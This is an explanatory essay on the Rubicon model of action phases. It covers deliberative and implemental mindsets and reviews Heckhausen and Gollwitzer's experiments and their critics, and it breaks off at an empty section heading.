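# The Rubicon Model of Action Phases and the Psychology of Becoming Committed

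## The distinction between choosing a goal and pursuing it

The Rubicon model of action phases is a psychological theory of how people get from wanting something to doing something about it. Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer, psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich, set out its central claim in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind* (1987). They argued that making a decision changes how people think. People weigh whether a goal is worth pursuing until they decide to pursue it, and then they mostly stop weighing and work out how to achieve it. The model is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army to begin a civil war.

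### From a wish to a goal

A bookkeeper might wonder for a year whether to retrain as a nurse. At this stage, retraining is a *wish*. If she also wants to buy a flat and cannot afford both, she has to choose, and two considerations matter.

*Desirability* is the value she expects from the outcome, which depends on how pleasant or unpleasant the consequences would be, soon and later, and how likely they are to follow once she has qualified. These include her family's opinion of her and any enjoyment of the training itself. *Feasibility* is her chance of getting the outcome at all, which depends on whether she can pass the exams, find the time and get a place at a college. Gollwitzer (1990), in *Action Phases and Mind-Sets*, adds that people have to judge a wish alongside their other wishes. For example, dining in fine restaurants looks less attractive to someone who also wants a house, and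 learning tennis looks more feasible to a busy person who is already hoping for a long holiday.

Then one evening she decides. She has not resigned from her job or paid a fee, but "it would be good to be a nurse" has become "I intend to become a nurse". Heckhausen and Gollwitzer call this a *goal intention*, a wish that has become binding, in the form "I intend to reach Z". *Commitment* means that she is now bound to the goal and treats the question of whether to pursue it as closed unless something reopens it. Gollwitzer describes this as a feeling of determination and a sense of obligation towards the goal.

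William James drew the line differently in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He held that we wish for something if we want it but sense that we cannot have it, and will it if we believe it is in our power. By that test, the bookkeeper already willed her goal as soon as she thought nursing college was within her reach. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer add a further step, because a wish can be attractive, feasible and at the top of her list without being something she intends.

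### What expectancy-value theory left unexplained

Whether that further step is needed depends on how far one can get without it. For about fifty years before 1987, most research on human motivation tried to do without it, using what psychologists call expectancy-value theory. In its shortest form:

strength of motivation = expectancy × value

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks success is, from 0 to 1, and value is how much success would be worth to her. These roughly correspond to feasibility and desirability. If the bookkeeper values nursing at 80 and thinks her chance of qualifying is 0.5, the product is 40, which is higher than the 30 for an office job that she values at 30 and is certain to keep. Because expectancy and value are multiplied, there is no motivation if either is zero.

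The American psychologist John Atkinson gave the theory an influential form in 1957, for tasks that people attempt for the satisfaction of succeeding. He assumed that success is worth more when the task is harder. If the chance of success is P, the value of success is 1 − P, and the motivation to attempt the task is proportional to P × (1 − P). That product is 0.25 when P is 0.5, and 0.09 when P is 0.1 or 0.9, so people should prefer tasks of moderate difficulty.

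Atkinson also hoped that the tendency that leads someone to choose a task would explain how hard she works at it and how well she performs. According to Gollwitzer, studies sometimes found that stronger motivation improved performance, but more often they did not. Atkinson responded that each task has its own ideal level of motivation, so people can be overmotivated as well as undermotivated. This may be true, but researchers must first establish the ideal level for every kind of task, a job Gollwitzer compares to that of Sisyphus. Until they have done so, almost any result fits the theory.

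Two other findings were harder to reconcile with Atkinson's formula. By 1968, Edwin Locke had collected evidence that people perform better when they take on goals of more than middling difficulty, whereas the formula predicts that motivation peaks at middling difficulty. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer reconcile Locke's evidence with the formula by arguing that the formula predicts which task people will choose, while Locke was studying people who already had a goal and were working towards it. This reinterprets old results but doesn't test the explanation, since Locke varied the difficulty of the goal and not whether people had decided on it. The second finding is that people who run into an obstacle on the way to a chosen goal commonly try harder. By the formula, a setback should lower motivation because it lowers the expectancy of success. Eric Klinger, an American psychologist, emphasized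 this finding in 1977.

People do not always do what they intend to do. Gollwitzer's *The Goal Concept*, a 2018 article based on his presidential address from the year before, cites a correlation of about .30 between the strength of people's intentions and their attainment of the goal, which means that intention strength accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. This figure is usually, and rightly, used as evidence against the idea that strong motivation is enough. Because it concerns intentions rather than wishes, it is also a reason for caution about the Rubicon model. Even if becoming bound to a goal is a real event, most of the difference between success and failure depends on other things.

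### How psychologists separated the two problems, and lost the separation

These ideas would have been familiar to the German psychologists who studied the will in the early twentieth century. The best known of them, Narziss Ach, explained his approach to a congress of naturalists and physicians in a lecture published as *On Volition* (1910). When educated adults hear the word "mother", they think at once of "father" in 80–90% of cases, because experience has tied the two together. If they are asked beforehand to find a rhyme, they think of "brother" instead. The learned association is as strong as ever, but what Ach called a *determining tendency*, an after-effect of the act of will, now guides their thinking in line with the intention. He held that this tendency works unconsciously, so someone who resolves to do a thing at a certain hour tomorrow will normally do it then without first having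 to recall the resolution.

Ach also found a way to measure the strength of an intention. His subjects read rows of nonsense syllables aloud repeatedly until each syllable tended to call up the next. Then he showed them one of the learned syllables and gave them a task that required a different response, such as producing a rhyme or swapping the first and third letters. He timed the answers in thousandths of a second. Answers took considerably longer when the habit conflicted with the intention, and at equal effort the delay depended on how strong the habit was. By adding repetitions, he could strengthen the habit as much as he liked and so find out how much resistance an intention could overcome.

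Ach did not study where his subjects' intentions came from, as the experimenter assigned them. Gollwitzer reports that the will psychologists, despite their many disagreements, agreed on separating the pursuit of a goal from the "battle of motives", their term for the process by which a person settles on one. They studied the pursuit of goals and did not investigate how people choose them.

Kurt Lewin, who came after Ach, used different theories for choosing a goal and pursuing it. For *goal setting*, which goal a person will choose, he and his colleagues used expectancy times value. For *goal striving*, behaviour directed at a goal the person already has, he proposed a theory of tension systems, in which the force that moves someone depends on how attractive the goal is and how far away it seems.

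After Lewin, psychologists largely neglected goal striving for several decades. Gollwitzer thinks this was probably because expectancy-value research on goal setting was so successful that it took up everyone's attention. Lewin himself contributed to the neglect, because his late work on how people raise and lower their aspirations drew Atkinson and others towards studying how people choose goals. Language also played some part. The University of Konstanz's *The work of Narziss Ach* attributes Ach's limited international reception to his publishing in German, in books that are now hard to find. When Brown (1929) introduced Lewin's experiments to American readers in *The Methods of Kurt Lewin in the Psychology of Action and Affection*, he counted them among fields of research "almost unknown in America".

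This history should be read with some care because most of it comes from Gollwitzer and his co-authors, whose own theory comes at the end of it. Their accounts also vary. The 1987 paper puts Ach at the head of the older tradition, while *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020) describes the model as heavily influenced by Lewin. The outline is not in much doubt, though, because Atkinson himself listed choosing and persisting as separate problems in 1957, before trying to solve both with one formula.

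### The revival in the 1980s

Klinger's work on people's "current concerns" returned to goal striving in 1977. In 1983 the German psychologist Julius Kuhl restored the full distinction, under the names "choice motivation" and "control motivation". He assumed that many impulses act on a person at once and keep changing in strength. If so, the motivation that led the bookkeeper to choose nursing will not be enough to get her through three years of training. She also has to shield the goal from whatever else attracts her. Kuhl considered the expectancy-value models, including a 1977 model by Heckhausen, more or less good theories of choice. He also separated his research on volition from the philosophical argument about free will. "Volition" here means a set of psychological processes, which a determinist can study too.

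In 1985, Heckhausen and Kuhl traced the path from wishes to action, calling the processes before an intention forms motivational and those after it volitional. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer built on these terms in 1987, using *motivation* only for choosing and evaluating goals and *volition* for planning and carrying out a goal already chosen. People use "motivation" for both in everyday speech, and most psychologists did too, which Heckhausen and Gollwitzer thought had caused great confusion.

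They also put the two in order of time. Most theories of action then current arranged goals by level, with abstract aims at the top and concrete steps beneath. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer followed a single course of action from beginning to end instead, and divided it into four phases:

- In the *predecisional* phase, a person deliberates over which of her wishes to pursue.
- In the *preactional* phase, after the decision, she plans when, where and how to act.
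- In the *actional* phase, she does what the goal requires and keeps at it when it gets difficult.
- In the *postactional* phase, she compares what she achieved with what she wanted, and considers whether to stop or go on.

In the model, deliberating and evaluating are motivational phases, while planning and acting are volitional. The Rubicon is the boundary between deliberating and planning, so a person crosses it before starting to act. A bookkeeper considering a course crosses it on the evening she makes up her mind, perhaps months before her first class.

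### What the Rubicon stands for

The Rubicon marked the border between Italy and the province of Cisalpine Gaul. Caesar began a civil war when he led his legions across it towards Rome in 49 BC, and he is traditionally said to have declared "Alea iacta est" ("the die is cast"). Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, write that he committed himself irrevocably by crossing the river.

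Most human decisions, unlike Caesar's crossing, can be reversed. The bookkeeper loses nothing if she changes her mind the next morning, and a moderate amount if she leaves the course in its third week. In 1990, Gollwitzer listed the literal reading of the metaphor among the misconceptions about the model. He explained that the allusion is less to a point of no return than to "putting incessant deliberation to a rest". Caesar's crossing closed off his retreat and ended his hesitation, but only the end of hesitation carries over to ordinary life.

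This also separates the model from another use of the word "commitment". Researchers on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict, tied commitment to carrying out an action. Behaviour is harder to take back than thought, so commitment in their sense is somewhat like a point of no return. Gollwitzer means an obligation to a goal, which is closer to commitment to a marriage or an organisation. The bookkeeper who has decided but not yet acted is already committed in Gollwitzer's sense, though hardly at all as the dissonance researchers used the word.

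It is less clear how firmly the decision ends deliberation, and the claim has softened over the years. In 1987 Heckhausen and Gollwitzer assumed that a decision "precluded" further deliberation. Three years later Gollwitzer wrote of a "rather durable" commitment, one that does not give way at the first obstacle. By 2018 he was discussing people who reopen the question while pursuing a goal, when their progress disappoints them. The later version is more believable but harder to test, because an occasional return to deliberation no longer counts against it.

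If the bookkeeper can reverse her decision, something else has to keep her to it. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer held that moving from deliberation to implementation involves "a qualitative leap" in how the mind works. A defender of the older formula can reply that there is no leap. On this view, nursing scored 40 and the office job 30, "deciding" is our word for the moment when she noticed, and if the scores change tomorrow, so will her choice. Her later persistence is weak evidence for either view, because going back is worth less once she has resigned and paid the fees, so she would carry on even if she were only weighing her options. A better test is whether her thinking changes after she has decided but before she has done anything, when the options are worth the same as they were an hour earlier. If it does, the decision itself has changed how she thinks.

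Even Heckhausen and Gollwitzer advised against exaggerating the contrast, since both states of mind presumably draw on the same basic mental processes. So it is still unclear whether deciding is a change in kind or only the point at which one wish comes to outweigh the rest.

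## The four phases and the step from wish to binding goal

Whether deciding is a change in kind depends partly on what is supposed to happen before and after it. The Rubicon model divides a course of action into four phases, separated by three points: the decision, the first step towards the goal, and the end of the effort. Each phase has its own task, which a person has to deal with before moving on.

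### Deliberating, and when to stop

People deliberate because they have more wishes than they can act on. Some wishes contradict each other, some are too difficult, and there isn't enough time for all the rest. Gollwitzer traces wishes to a person's motives, so someone who cares a lot about power and little about company will mostly have wishes about power. In the predecisional phase, the person chooses among her wishes by how desirable and feasible they are. The phase ends when she commits to one.

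Many of the questions the bookkeeper has to ask about a wish, such as whether her circumstances will help or hinder her, have no firm answer. Achtziger and Gollwitzer point out that people rarely answer all such questions and usually lack the time even to try, so something other than having all the answers has to end deliberation.

In the model, this is the role of the *facit tendency* (compare the German *Fazit*, a conclusion), the tendency to decide, which grows as further thought becomes less likely to yield new information. In her first week of thinking about nursing, the bookkeeper learns about fees, shift work and exams. By the tenth month she is going over the same considerations again and feels a strong pull to decide. Even then, she decides only when she has reached a level of clarification that she set beforehand. That level is higher when the decision matters more to her, and lower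 when information takes more time, effort or money to get and think through. Someone choosing a career will want to know much more than someone choosing a newspaper, but may settle for less than they otherwise would if the only way to find out is to spend an unpaid month on a hospital ward.

This resembles the sensible rule of stopping any search when the next piece of information isn't worth the effort of getting it. The decision depends on how much a person has found out, not on how far one option is ahead, so she might decide between two nearly equal wishes, or put off a decision even though one wish has led from the start. The weak point is that Achtziger and Gollwitzer say whether importance and effort raise or lower the required level of clarification, but not how high it is to begin with. If a researcher infers the level from when the person decides, the rule will fit every case.

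In *From weighing to willing*, Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak (1990) studied what makes people feel closer to a decision. They had female undergraduates do mental exercises on two of their own unresolved problems. One was easy to act on, such as subscribing to a newspaper, and the other was difficult, such as breaking up with a boyfriend. In one thorough exercise, students weighed the value of the change and their expectations about it. In another, they planned how to carry out a decision they had not yet made and imagined themselves doing it. The less thorough exercises included daydreaming about the benefits of having decided, picturing a single action, and only thinking about various possible steps.

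The students felt closer to deciding after thorough weighing or planning than after the less thorough versions. The effect was no weaker for the difficult problem. Planning worked through the intentions to act that students formed while they planned. Neither exercise worked by making the change look more valuable or more likely to succeed.

Achtziger and Gollwitzer later summarised this experiment as showing that people who planned were quicker to decide. That overstates the result, because the experiment measured how close students felt to a decision, and people can feel close to a decision for years without making it. The result for weighing fits the facit tendency well. Students who examined the question thoroughly felt closer to a decision even though the option looked no better to them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that deciding is just noticing which option scores highest.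 The result for planning fits less well, since it means that people can plan before they decide and that planning can help them decide. Both results may also have arisen because students who had just worked hard on a problem felt that they ought to be nearer to solving it.

### Planning, and waiting for a chance

The preactional phase runs from the decision to the first action. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer call the decision "a more or less conscious event", so a person may not be able to say exactly when it happened. She often doesn't act right away, because she is busy with something else, no opportunity has come up, or the goal takes many steps with long pauses between them. Her task in the meantime is to work out when, where and how to act, and for how long.

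People don't always need a plan. According to Gollwitzer, they plan when something threatens smooth progress. For example, an opportunity may be rare, brief or hard to recognise, other goals may keep getting in the way, or it may be unclear what would count as finished. The plans that Gollwitzer later studied most are *implementation intentions*, which tie a specified situation to a specified response.

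When an opportunity does come, the model uses two quantities to work out whether she takes it. *Volitional strength* is the strength of her commitment to the goal. Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe it as a positive linear function of her motivation, meaning the goal's desirability and feasibility, so each extra unit of motivation adds the same amount of commitment. The *fiat tendency* (from the Latin for "let it be done") is the tendency to start acting now:

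fiat tendency = volitional strength × suitability of the situation

Suppose the bookkeeper has also decided to learn to swim. The following numbers are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her commitment is 0.8 to nursing and 0.6 to swimming. On Tuesday evening she could fill in her college application, but her school certificates are at her mother's house, so the situation's suitability for applying is only 0.5. The swimming pool across the road is open and nearly empty, so the suitability for swimming is 0.9.

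- Nursing: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- Swimming: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The bookkeeper goes swimming on Tuesday, although she is more committed to nursing. In what Achtziger and Gollwitzer call *cross-sectional competition*, one situation suits several goals, and a person acts on the goal with the highest fiat tendency. Ranking the bookkeeper's commitments by what she did that day would therefore put them in the wrong order.

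Opportunities also compete over time, which Achtziger and Gollwitzer call *longitudinal competition*. The suitability of a situation depends partly on whether a better one is likely to follow. If the college stops taking applications at midnight, the certificates are as far away as before, but she can't wait for a later evening. Tuesday evening's suitability might then rise to 0.9, giving nursing a fiat tendency of 0.72, and she would ring her mother instead of going to the pool.

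Her commitment can change as well. Gollwitzer expects volitional strength to fall if a person repeatedly ignores good opportunities. If the bookkeeper goes swimming every evening for a month, even though those evenings would have suited the application, her commitment to nursing might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. She would then choose swimming even on an evening that suited both goals equally.

The formula makes sense of a common experience, but it is difficult to test. Circumstances enter it twice, because the bookkeeper already considered whether they would help her when she judged the goal's feasibility. This can be defended, since she was forecasting then and is now judging the situation she is actually in. A more serious difficulty is that researchers have to measure suitability before seeing what she does. Otherwise, they can explain any choice by saying that the situation must have suited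 it better.

### Acting, and trying harder

The actional phase begins with the first step and ends when the person has finished acting. Her task is to carry the action through, which means returning to it after interruptions and trying harder when it gets difficult. Volitional strength also acts here as a kind of threshold for effort, which seems to mean a limit on how hard she is prepared to work. Obstacles raise this limit. If the bookkeeper's commitment normally sustains two hours of study an evening, failing a practice exam might raise it to three. Expectancy-value theory, by contrast, predicts that she would study less.

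Gollwitzer follows Ach and other German will psychologists, who reported that this rise in effort is spontaneous and happens without awareness. They interpreted it as an attempt to hold on to the goal. Other psychologists had proposed instead that people set their effort by estimating their ability, the difficulty of the task and the value of success. Since Gollwitzer describes the increase as momentary, it can explain why someone keeps a goal after one bad exam, but it explains less well how anyone gets through three years of training.

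Heckhausen assumed that during this phase a mental representation of the goal directs a person's actions even when she is not aware of it. The bookkeeper can cycle to college every morning without thinking "I intend to become a nurse". Difficulty changes how she thinks about what she is doing. When the course is going well, she may see herself as becoming a nurse, but when she is stuck, she may think only about the dosage calculation in front of her.

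### Evaluating, and letting go of a goal

Once people stop acting, they enter the postactional phase and have to judge the result. They first ask whether they achieved the outcome they intended. This is easy to answer if the goal was to send a friend a birthday present, but difficult if it was to prepare well for a mathematics test, because one can always prepare more. Gollwitzer suggests that in such cases people can set a stopping rule, such as finishing when they can solve every other practice problem.

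She also has to ask whether the outcome was worth as much as she expected, and she can't answer until its consequences arrive. The bookkeeper may qualify in June and discover only after a winter of night shifts that she overestimated how much she would enjoy the work. She can use that knowledge the next time she deliberates.

If the result matches the goal, she *deactivates* the goal, so that it no longer guides what she does. If it falls short, she can lower her standard, perhaps by settling for a job as a care assistant, and then deactivate the goal. Or she can keep the original standard and try again, ideally with a better plan. For people who do none of these things, the goal comes to mind whenever a situation looks suitable and takes attention away from other things. Gollwitzer thinks this can turn a person into a procrastinator.

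It may be easier to drop a goal when there is another to replace it. Achtziger and Gollwitzer cite an experiment, published by Beckmann in 1994, on people who had done badly on an intelligence test. Those who expected another test in the next round could stop thinking about their score, while the others kept thinking about it. In *Das Rubikonmodell*, a lecture on the model, Goschke (2017) says that after repeated failure, some people can neither reach the goal nor let go of it, and dwell on the failure until they cannot act.

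The idea that unfinished goals stay active comes from Lewin, who thought that an intention creates tension until the person carries it out. His student Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. This finding did not hold up well. Goschke counts more than 150 replication studies up to about 1965, with over 10,000 participants, and quotes a 1968 review that dismissed the question as "essentially a nonproblem".

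Later experiments gave Lewin's idea better support by measuring reaction times instead of recall. In 1993 Goschke and Julius Kuhl had people memorise two lists of actions, one for setting a table and one for clearing a desk, and then told them which list they would have to carry out. On a recognition test, the participants responded faster to words from that list than to words they had learned equally well from the other. The difference disappeared when they expected only to observe. In 1998 Marsh and colleagues found that people also recognised intention-related words faster when they had to tell words from non-words, but after carrying out the intention, they responded to the same words more slowly than to neutral ones.

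This is roughly what deactivation should look like. However, the participants in Goschke and Kuhl's experiment were going to set the table because the experimenters had told them to. The result is evidence about how people hold any intention in mind until they carry it out, but it does not show whether choosing the goal themselves makes a difference.

### What the decision adds

The formula for volitional strength seems to undermine the importance of the decision. If strength is a linear function of motivation, then:

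volitional strength = a + b × motivation

Here *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* greater than zero. In the invented example in which nursing scored 40 and the office job 30, setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 0.02 gives strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. The order and ratio are the same as before. For any positive *b*, the goal a person wanted most before deciding would also have the greatest volitional strength if she committed to it. A sceptic could conclude that volitional strength is the old quantity multiplied by a constant and renamed.

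One answer is that the decision determines which wishes can lead to action. Only goal intentions have a fiat tendency, so the decision in effect multiplies that tendency by 0 or 1. While a person is undecided, even a wish with a strength of 0.9 in a perfect situation should lead to no action. A goal with a strength of only 0.3, in a situation with a suitability of 0.5, has a fiat tendency of 0.15, and the person acts on it if no other goal competes. A theory based only on desirability and feasibility would predict the opposite.

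The decision also changes how the strength of a goal develops. Gollwitzer's linear formula gives only the starting value, based on how desirable and feasible the goal seemed to the person before she chose it. After that, obstacles can raise the strength and ignored opportunities can lower it, whereas the strength of a wish should simply follow its prospects.

The idea of a switch is the bolder of these claims and the harder to test. If the bookkeeper orders a college prospectus while she is still undecided about nursing, she appears to be acting on a mere wish. A defender of the model can reply that she had decided on a smaller goal, getting the prospectus. If decisions need not be fully conscious, the defender can always claim that one preceded the action. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking people to choose when a signal appears, because the moment of choice is then known independently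 of what they do next. In everyday life, researchers mostly have to rely on what people report.

The claim about obstacles is easier to check, because effort can be measured. But Gollwitzer's evidence that effort increases spontaneously comes from German will psychologists, who often assigned people their tasks. Increased effort on an assigned task shows that people defend their goals, but not that a decision made them do so.

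### Impulses, habits and rival goals

Much of what people do in a day does not seem to follow the four phases in order. Habits and automatic responses fall outside the model by definition, because Achtziger and Gollwitzer use "action" in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, for behaviour that has a meaning for the person doing it. Gollwitzer also calls it a misconception that deliberation must come immediately before every action. People often resume something they had interrupted, or take an opportunity they had been waiting for. Someone who decided years ago to become a psychologist needs only to notice a chance to make progress. Similarly, the bookkeeper's nightly study may have become a routine, but it still stems from a decision.

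Impulsive actions are harder for the model to explain when the decision is important. Buying a bar of chocolate on a whim fits the model, because the stakes are low and a person needs little clarification before deciding. But if the bookkeeper resigns in a fit of temper, she makes an important decision with almost no clarification, when according to the model she should need a lot. Her resignation isn't an automatic response either, since she could give her reasons for it. The more plausible explanation is that the model describes how people decide when they deliberate, and that they sometimes don't. Her haste could also be explained by anger making it harder to think, but a similar explanation would fit almost any hasty decision.

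Goals that people acquire without awareness raise a similar problem. The model allows a goal to guide action outside awareness after the person has committed to it. But if her surroundings could trigger a goal she had never considered, she would be pursuing it without having decided to, which the model's sequence of phases does not account for.

The model describes the pursuit of a single goal, but most people have several at once. Gorges and Grund (2017), in *Aiming at a Moving Target*, note that people typically list between 10 and 15 when asked. On their reading of the model, choosing one goal and devaluing the alternatives should protect a person from interference. But they cite research in which rejected alternatives made people's experience and performance worse, even when people only had them in mind and never switched. Conflicting goals could also make people doubt a choice they had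 already made.

Gollwitzer accepted in 1990 that phases may overlap across different goals. The bookkeeper can think about a holiday while she cycles to college, provided that cycling takes little attention. He did not expect anyone to weigh the pros and cons of a *chosen* goal between deciding on it and starting to act. Doubting the chosen goal during that time would contradict this expectation, though being distracted by a rejected goal would not. Gorges and Grund add that in newer descriptions of the model, people can suspend a goal and come back to it, which allows for switching between goals.

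It can also be unclear which phase a person is in. When the bookkeeper asks herself which college to attend, she is planning how to become a nurse. But Gollwitzer accepts that people form smaller goals to serve larger ones, and that they weigh the desirability and feasibility of the smaller goals too, so the bookkeeper is also deliberating about a college. Her thinking belongs to one phase or the other depending on which goal a researcher is studying. This matters more in a study of people's lives than in a laboratory task with a single choice.

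Goschke also thinks the model neglects differences between people, since some dwell on their situation while others act. His other objection is that it neglects the balance between protecting a goal and changing it. A student who shuts out everything except her revision will concentrate well, but she may also ignore a letter telling her that the college is about to close. People who pursue a goal sensibly have to keep monitoring their surroundings for reasons to switch, so their decision never completely settles whether to pursue it.

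Achtziger and Gollwitzer's general defence is that the model is an "idealized structural model", so it need not match every real course of action. They called the phases "natural" in the 2008 edition of their chapter and, more cautiously, "distinct" ten years later. Calling the model idealized is a reasonable answer to the complaint that people skip phases or mix them up. But if exceptions do not count against the sequence, the sequence cannot provide much evidence that a decision changes anything.

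That evidence has to come from testing a claim that could be false. Keller and colleagues write that a later theory superseded the Rubicon model by giving each phase its own *mindset*, a way of thinking suited to the phase's task. If people who have just decided think the same way as people still weighing their options, that theory is wrong.

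## How deliberating and planning change attention and thought

That later theory is the mindset theory of action phases, which Gollwitzer set out in 1990. It starts from what would help a person get through each phase. While the bookkeeper is choosing between nursing and a flat, she needs to take in information on every side and judge it fairly, because missing a drawback or overestimating her chances could lead to a bad choice. Once she has chosen nursing, thinking about its merits is of little use to her. She needs to know when applications open and where her certificates are, and new doubts would only hold her up.

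Gollwitzer hypothesizes that working on each task activates the mental procedures that suit it. Weighing options should produce a *deliberative mindset*, which is open-minded and even-handed. Planning should produce an *implemental mindset*, which is focused on execution, optimistic about the goal and closed to information that doesn't serve it. These predictions need testing because they are based on what would be useful, and minds don't always work in the most useful way.

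The tests also depend on the claim that these ways of thinking outlast the task that produced them. Gollwitzer and Keller (2016), in *Mindset Theory*, distinguish a mindset, which carries over to later tasks, from a *task set*, a way of working that someone adopts for one job, such as adding up numbers, and drops when the job is over. If the bookkeeper spends half an hour weighing up nursing and then picks up a newspaper, she should read that more open-mindedly too. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990), in *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets*, explained this with a model by Smith and Branscombe, in which intensive practice strengthens a mental procedure and people go on using it in a later task if the task allows it. Arithmetic doesn't allow weighing or planning, so the effect should not appear there.

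Carry-over also solves a methodological problem. If experimenters ask people to list pros and cons and then find them thinking about pros and cons, they have learned only that people followed instructions. Gollwitzer (2003) recalls a similar concern about an early experiment in which he and Ronald Kinney presented the same task in a weighing version and a planning version. They worried that they had created task sets. In many later experiments, researchers therefore create the mindset in one study and measure it in another that they present as unrelated.

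### How experimenters create the two mindsets

The standard procedure comes from a second experiment by Gollwitzer and Kinney, published in 1989. Rahn (2016), in *Mindset Dynamics in Risk Taking*, describes it in detail. To create a deliberative mindset, the experimenter asks each participant to:

- name an important personal problem that she has not made up her mind about, in the form "Should I do X or not?"
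- list the good and bad consequences of doing it, over the next four weeks and in the long run
- do the same for not doing it
- estimate how likely each consequence is, and how good or bad it would be.

To create an implemental mindset, the experimenter asks her to:

- name a project that she has decided on but not started, usually one for the next three months
- list about five steps that the project requires
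- write down when, where and how she will take each step.

Either exercise takes about 20 minutes, though planners tend to finish sooner. When Gollwitzer and colleagues used the exercises, 24 of 26 deliberating men said afterwards that they had not yet made their decision, while 25 of 26 planning men said that they had. The planners also felt more determined, at 8.2 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.6 for the deliberating men.

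In another method, people in a laboratory expect to take a test and can choose between two versions of it. The experimenter interrupts some of them just before they choose and others just after, and measures their thinking while they wait. Both groups have the same options and nobody has to write out a plan, so this method comes closer to isolating the effect of the decision.

### Thoughts and memory around a choice

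Heckhausen and Gollwitzer introduced the choice method in 1987. They told 82 female students that they would make up a story from a set of pictures as a test of creativity. Half the women could choose between two sets, one in drab black and white and the other in colour and full of detail. The experimenter assigned one of the sets to each of the others. To prevent snap choices, she told the choosers that they would have done better on an earlier test if they had picked its other version, and advised them to lean back and ponder.

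The experimenter interrupted some women 90 seconds after they had seen the sample pictures, and others 90 seconds after the choice or assignment. She then asked them to write down what they had been thinking. Two raters sorted the thoughts into weighing (the appeal of each set, the chance of doing well with it, and how to decide), planning the story, and anything irrelevant to the task. The average counts per person were:

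| Group | Weighing | Planning | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers, before choosing | 3.34 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Choosers, after choosing | 0.79 | 0.30 | 2.57 |
| Assigned, before assignment | 1.11 | 0.18 | 3.21 |
| Assigned, after assignment | 0.84 | 0.37 | 3.60 |

The women weighed their options about three quarters less once they had chosen. This fits the Rubicon model, but it would be expected even without the model, because the experimenter had told these women to ponder and they had nothing left to ponder after pressing the button. Most of the freed attention went to irrelevant matters such as the purpose of the experiment, and planning remained rare. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer suggest that the story needed little planning, since the women would not see the actual pictures until later.

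The results for planning fit less well with the idea that a decision transforms thinking. Planning thoughts became more common after both the choice and the assignment, and the analysis showed no difference between the two. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer accept this, and think that feeling they would soon have to act was enough to start both groups planning. If so, a person can start planning without having decided anything.

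Their second experiment measured roughly how many words 64 women could hold in mind at once, using a task that the women had no reason to connect with the choice. The experimenter read out lists of five, six or seven one-syllable nouns, and the women wrote each list down in order. They did this once at the start and again during an interruption.

The scores of women who were about to choose improved from 5.13 to 5.63. Scores barely changed among women who had just chosen (5.22 and 5.21) and in a control group whom the experimenter interrupted before the choice came up (5.34 and 5.29). A fourth group had chosen and were watching for the right mood in which to start their stories. Their scores fell from 5.41 to 5.22, a change small enough to be due to chance.

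Achtziger and Gollwitzer later cited this experiment as support for the idea that people who have decided are closed-minded, since the women who had chosen remembered fewer words than those who had not. But the starting scores suggest that being about to choose improved memory by half a word, and that having chosen did not impair it. The women who had already chosen performed like women with no choice to make. On this evidence, deliberating temporarily changes people's usual state of mind, which returns once they decide.

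Deliberation seems to make people take in more information without making them sharper in general. In a further experiment, people who were about to choose did no better at simple arithmetic than people who had chosen. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer also argued that if people about to choose were simply more alert, the women watching their mood should have been more alert too, but they did not improve. This argument is only moderately convincing, because monitoring one's mood while memorising words is a second task that could have cancelled out any benefit.

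### Fairy tales and other people's plans

Gollwitzer and colleagues tested carry-over more directly with 97 male students in Bochum, who spent about half an hour on the weighing exercise, on the planning exercise or looking at photographs of nature. The men then wrote the next three sentences of each of three unfinished fairy tales, believing that this was a separate test of creativity. In one tale, a widowed king has to go to war and knows nobody he can trust with his daughter.

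Raters counted how often the main character deliberated (weighed goals or asked for advice) and how often he planned or acted. Across the three tales, the average man wrote 1.00 deliberating episodes after weighing, 0.71 after the photographs and 0.38 after planning. The averages for planning and acting were 5.81, 6.94 and 7.85, in the same order. None of the men suspected a link between the two parts.

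These effects are modest. The correlations with the type of exercise were .21 and .29, so the exercise accounted for about 4% and 8% of the variation in what the men wrote. All the groups wrote far more about action than about deliberation, probably because a fairy tale's plot has to advance.

The effects lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Gollwitzer and colleagues point out that bringing an idea to mind usually affects people for only seconds or a few minutes, so they think the exercises had strengthened procedures and not just ideas. This is reasonable, but it limits what the experiment can show about deciding, because the planners had both made a decision and just practised writing down plans. Either could have led them to send the king's messengers out.

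Their other experiment, with male students in Munich, used the choice method. The men expected to make a collage and could choose between black-and-white and colour cuttings. They saw slides of eight people with a dilemma, such as an elderly woman wondering whether to have her grandchildren to stay for the summer. Each character had two thoughts about the consequences and two about carrying the idea out. The elderly woman, for example, thought that the children could help in the garden but might break the china, and that she would write to her daughter first and then ring her. After spending five minutes counting the faces of geometrical figures, the men tried to complete the characters' thoughts from memory.

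Gollwitzer and colleagues recruited 69 men, but their main analysis covers 51. Men who had not yet chosen recalled an average of 7.29 thoughts about consequences and 4.88 about carrying things out. Men who had chosen recalled fewer thoughts about consequences (6.11) than about carrying things out (8.17). A control group with no choice to make recalled about equal numbers of each (6.87 and 6.63).

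The groups differed mostly in memory for plans. Their memory for consequences, taken alone, did not differ reliably. The men who had chosen remembered more about carrying things out than the controls did, which suggests, as the noun experiment did not, that people change after a decision and don't merely return to normal. The support is weak, though, because the analysis tested for a trend across all three groups, not for that particular difference.

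The groups also had different reasons for looking at the slides. The undecided men were using them to judge whether black-and-white or colour pictures would suit them, while the others were filling time until their cuttings arrived. It is hard to see why this would damage memory for plans in particular, but it could have kept the undecided men thinking about pros and cons. If so, the slides as well as the pending decision shaped what they remembered.

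### What people notice

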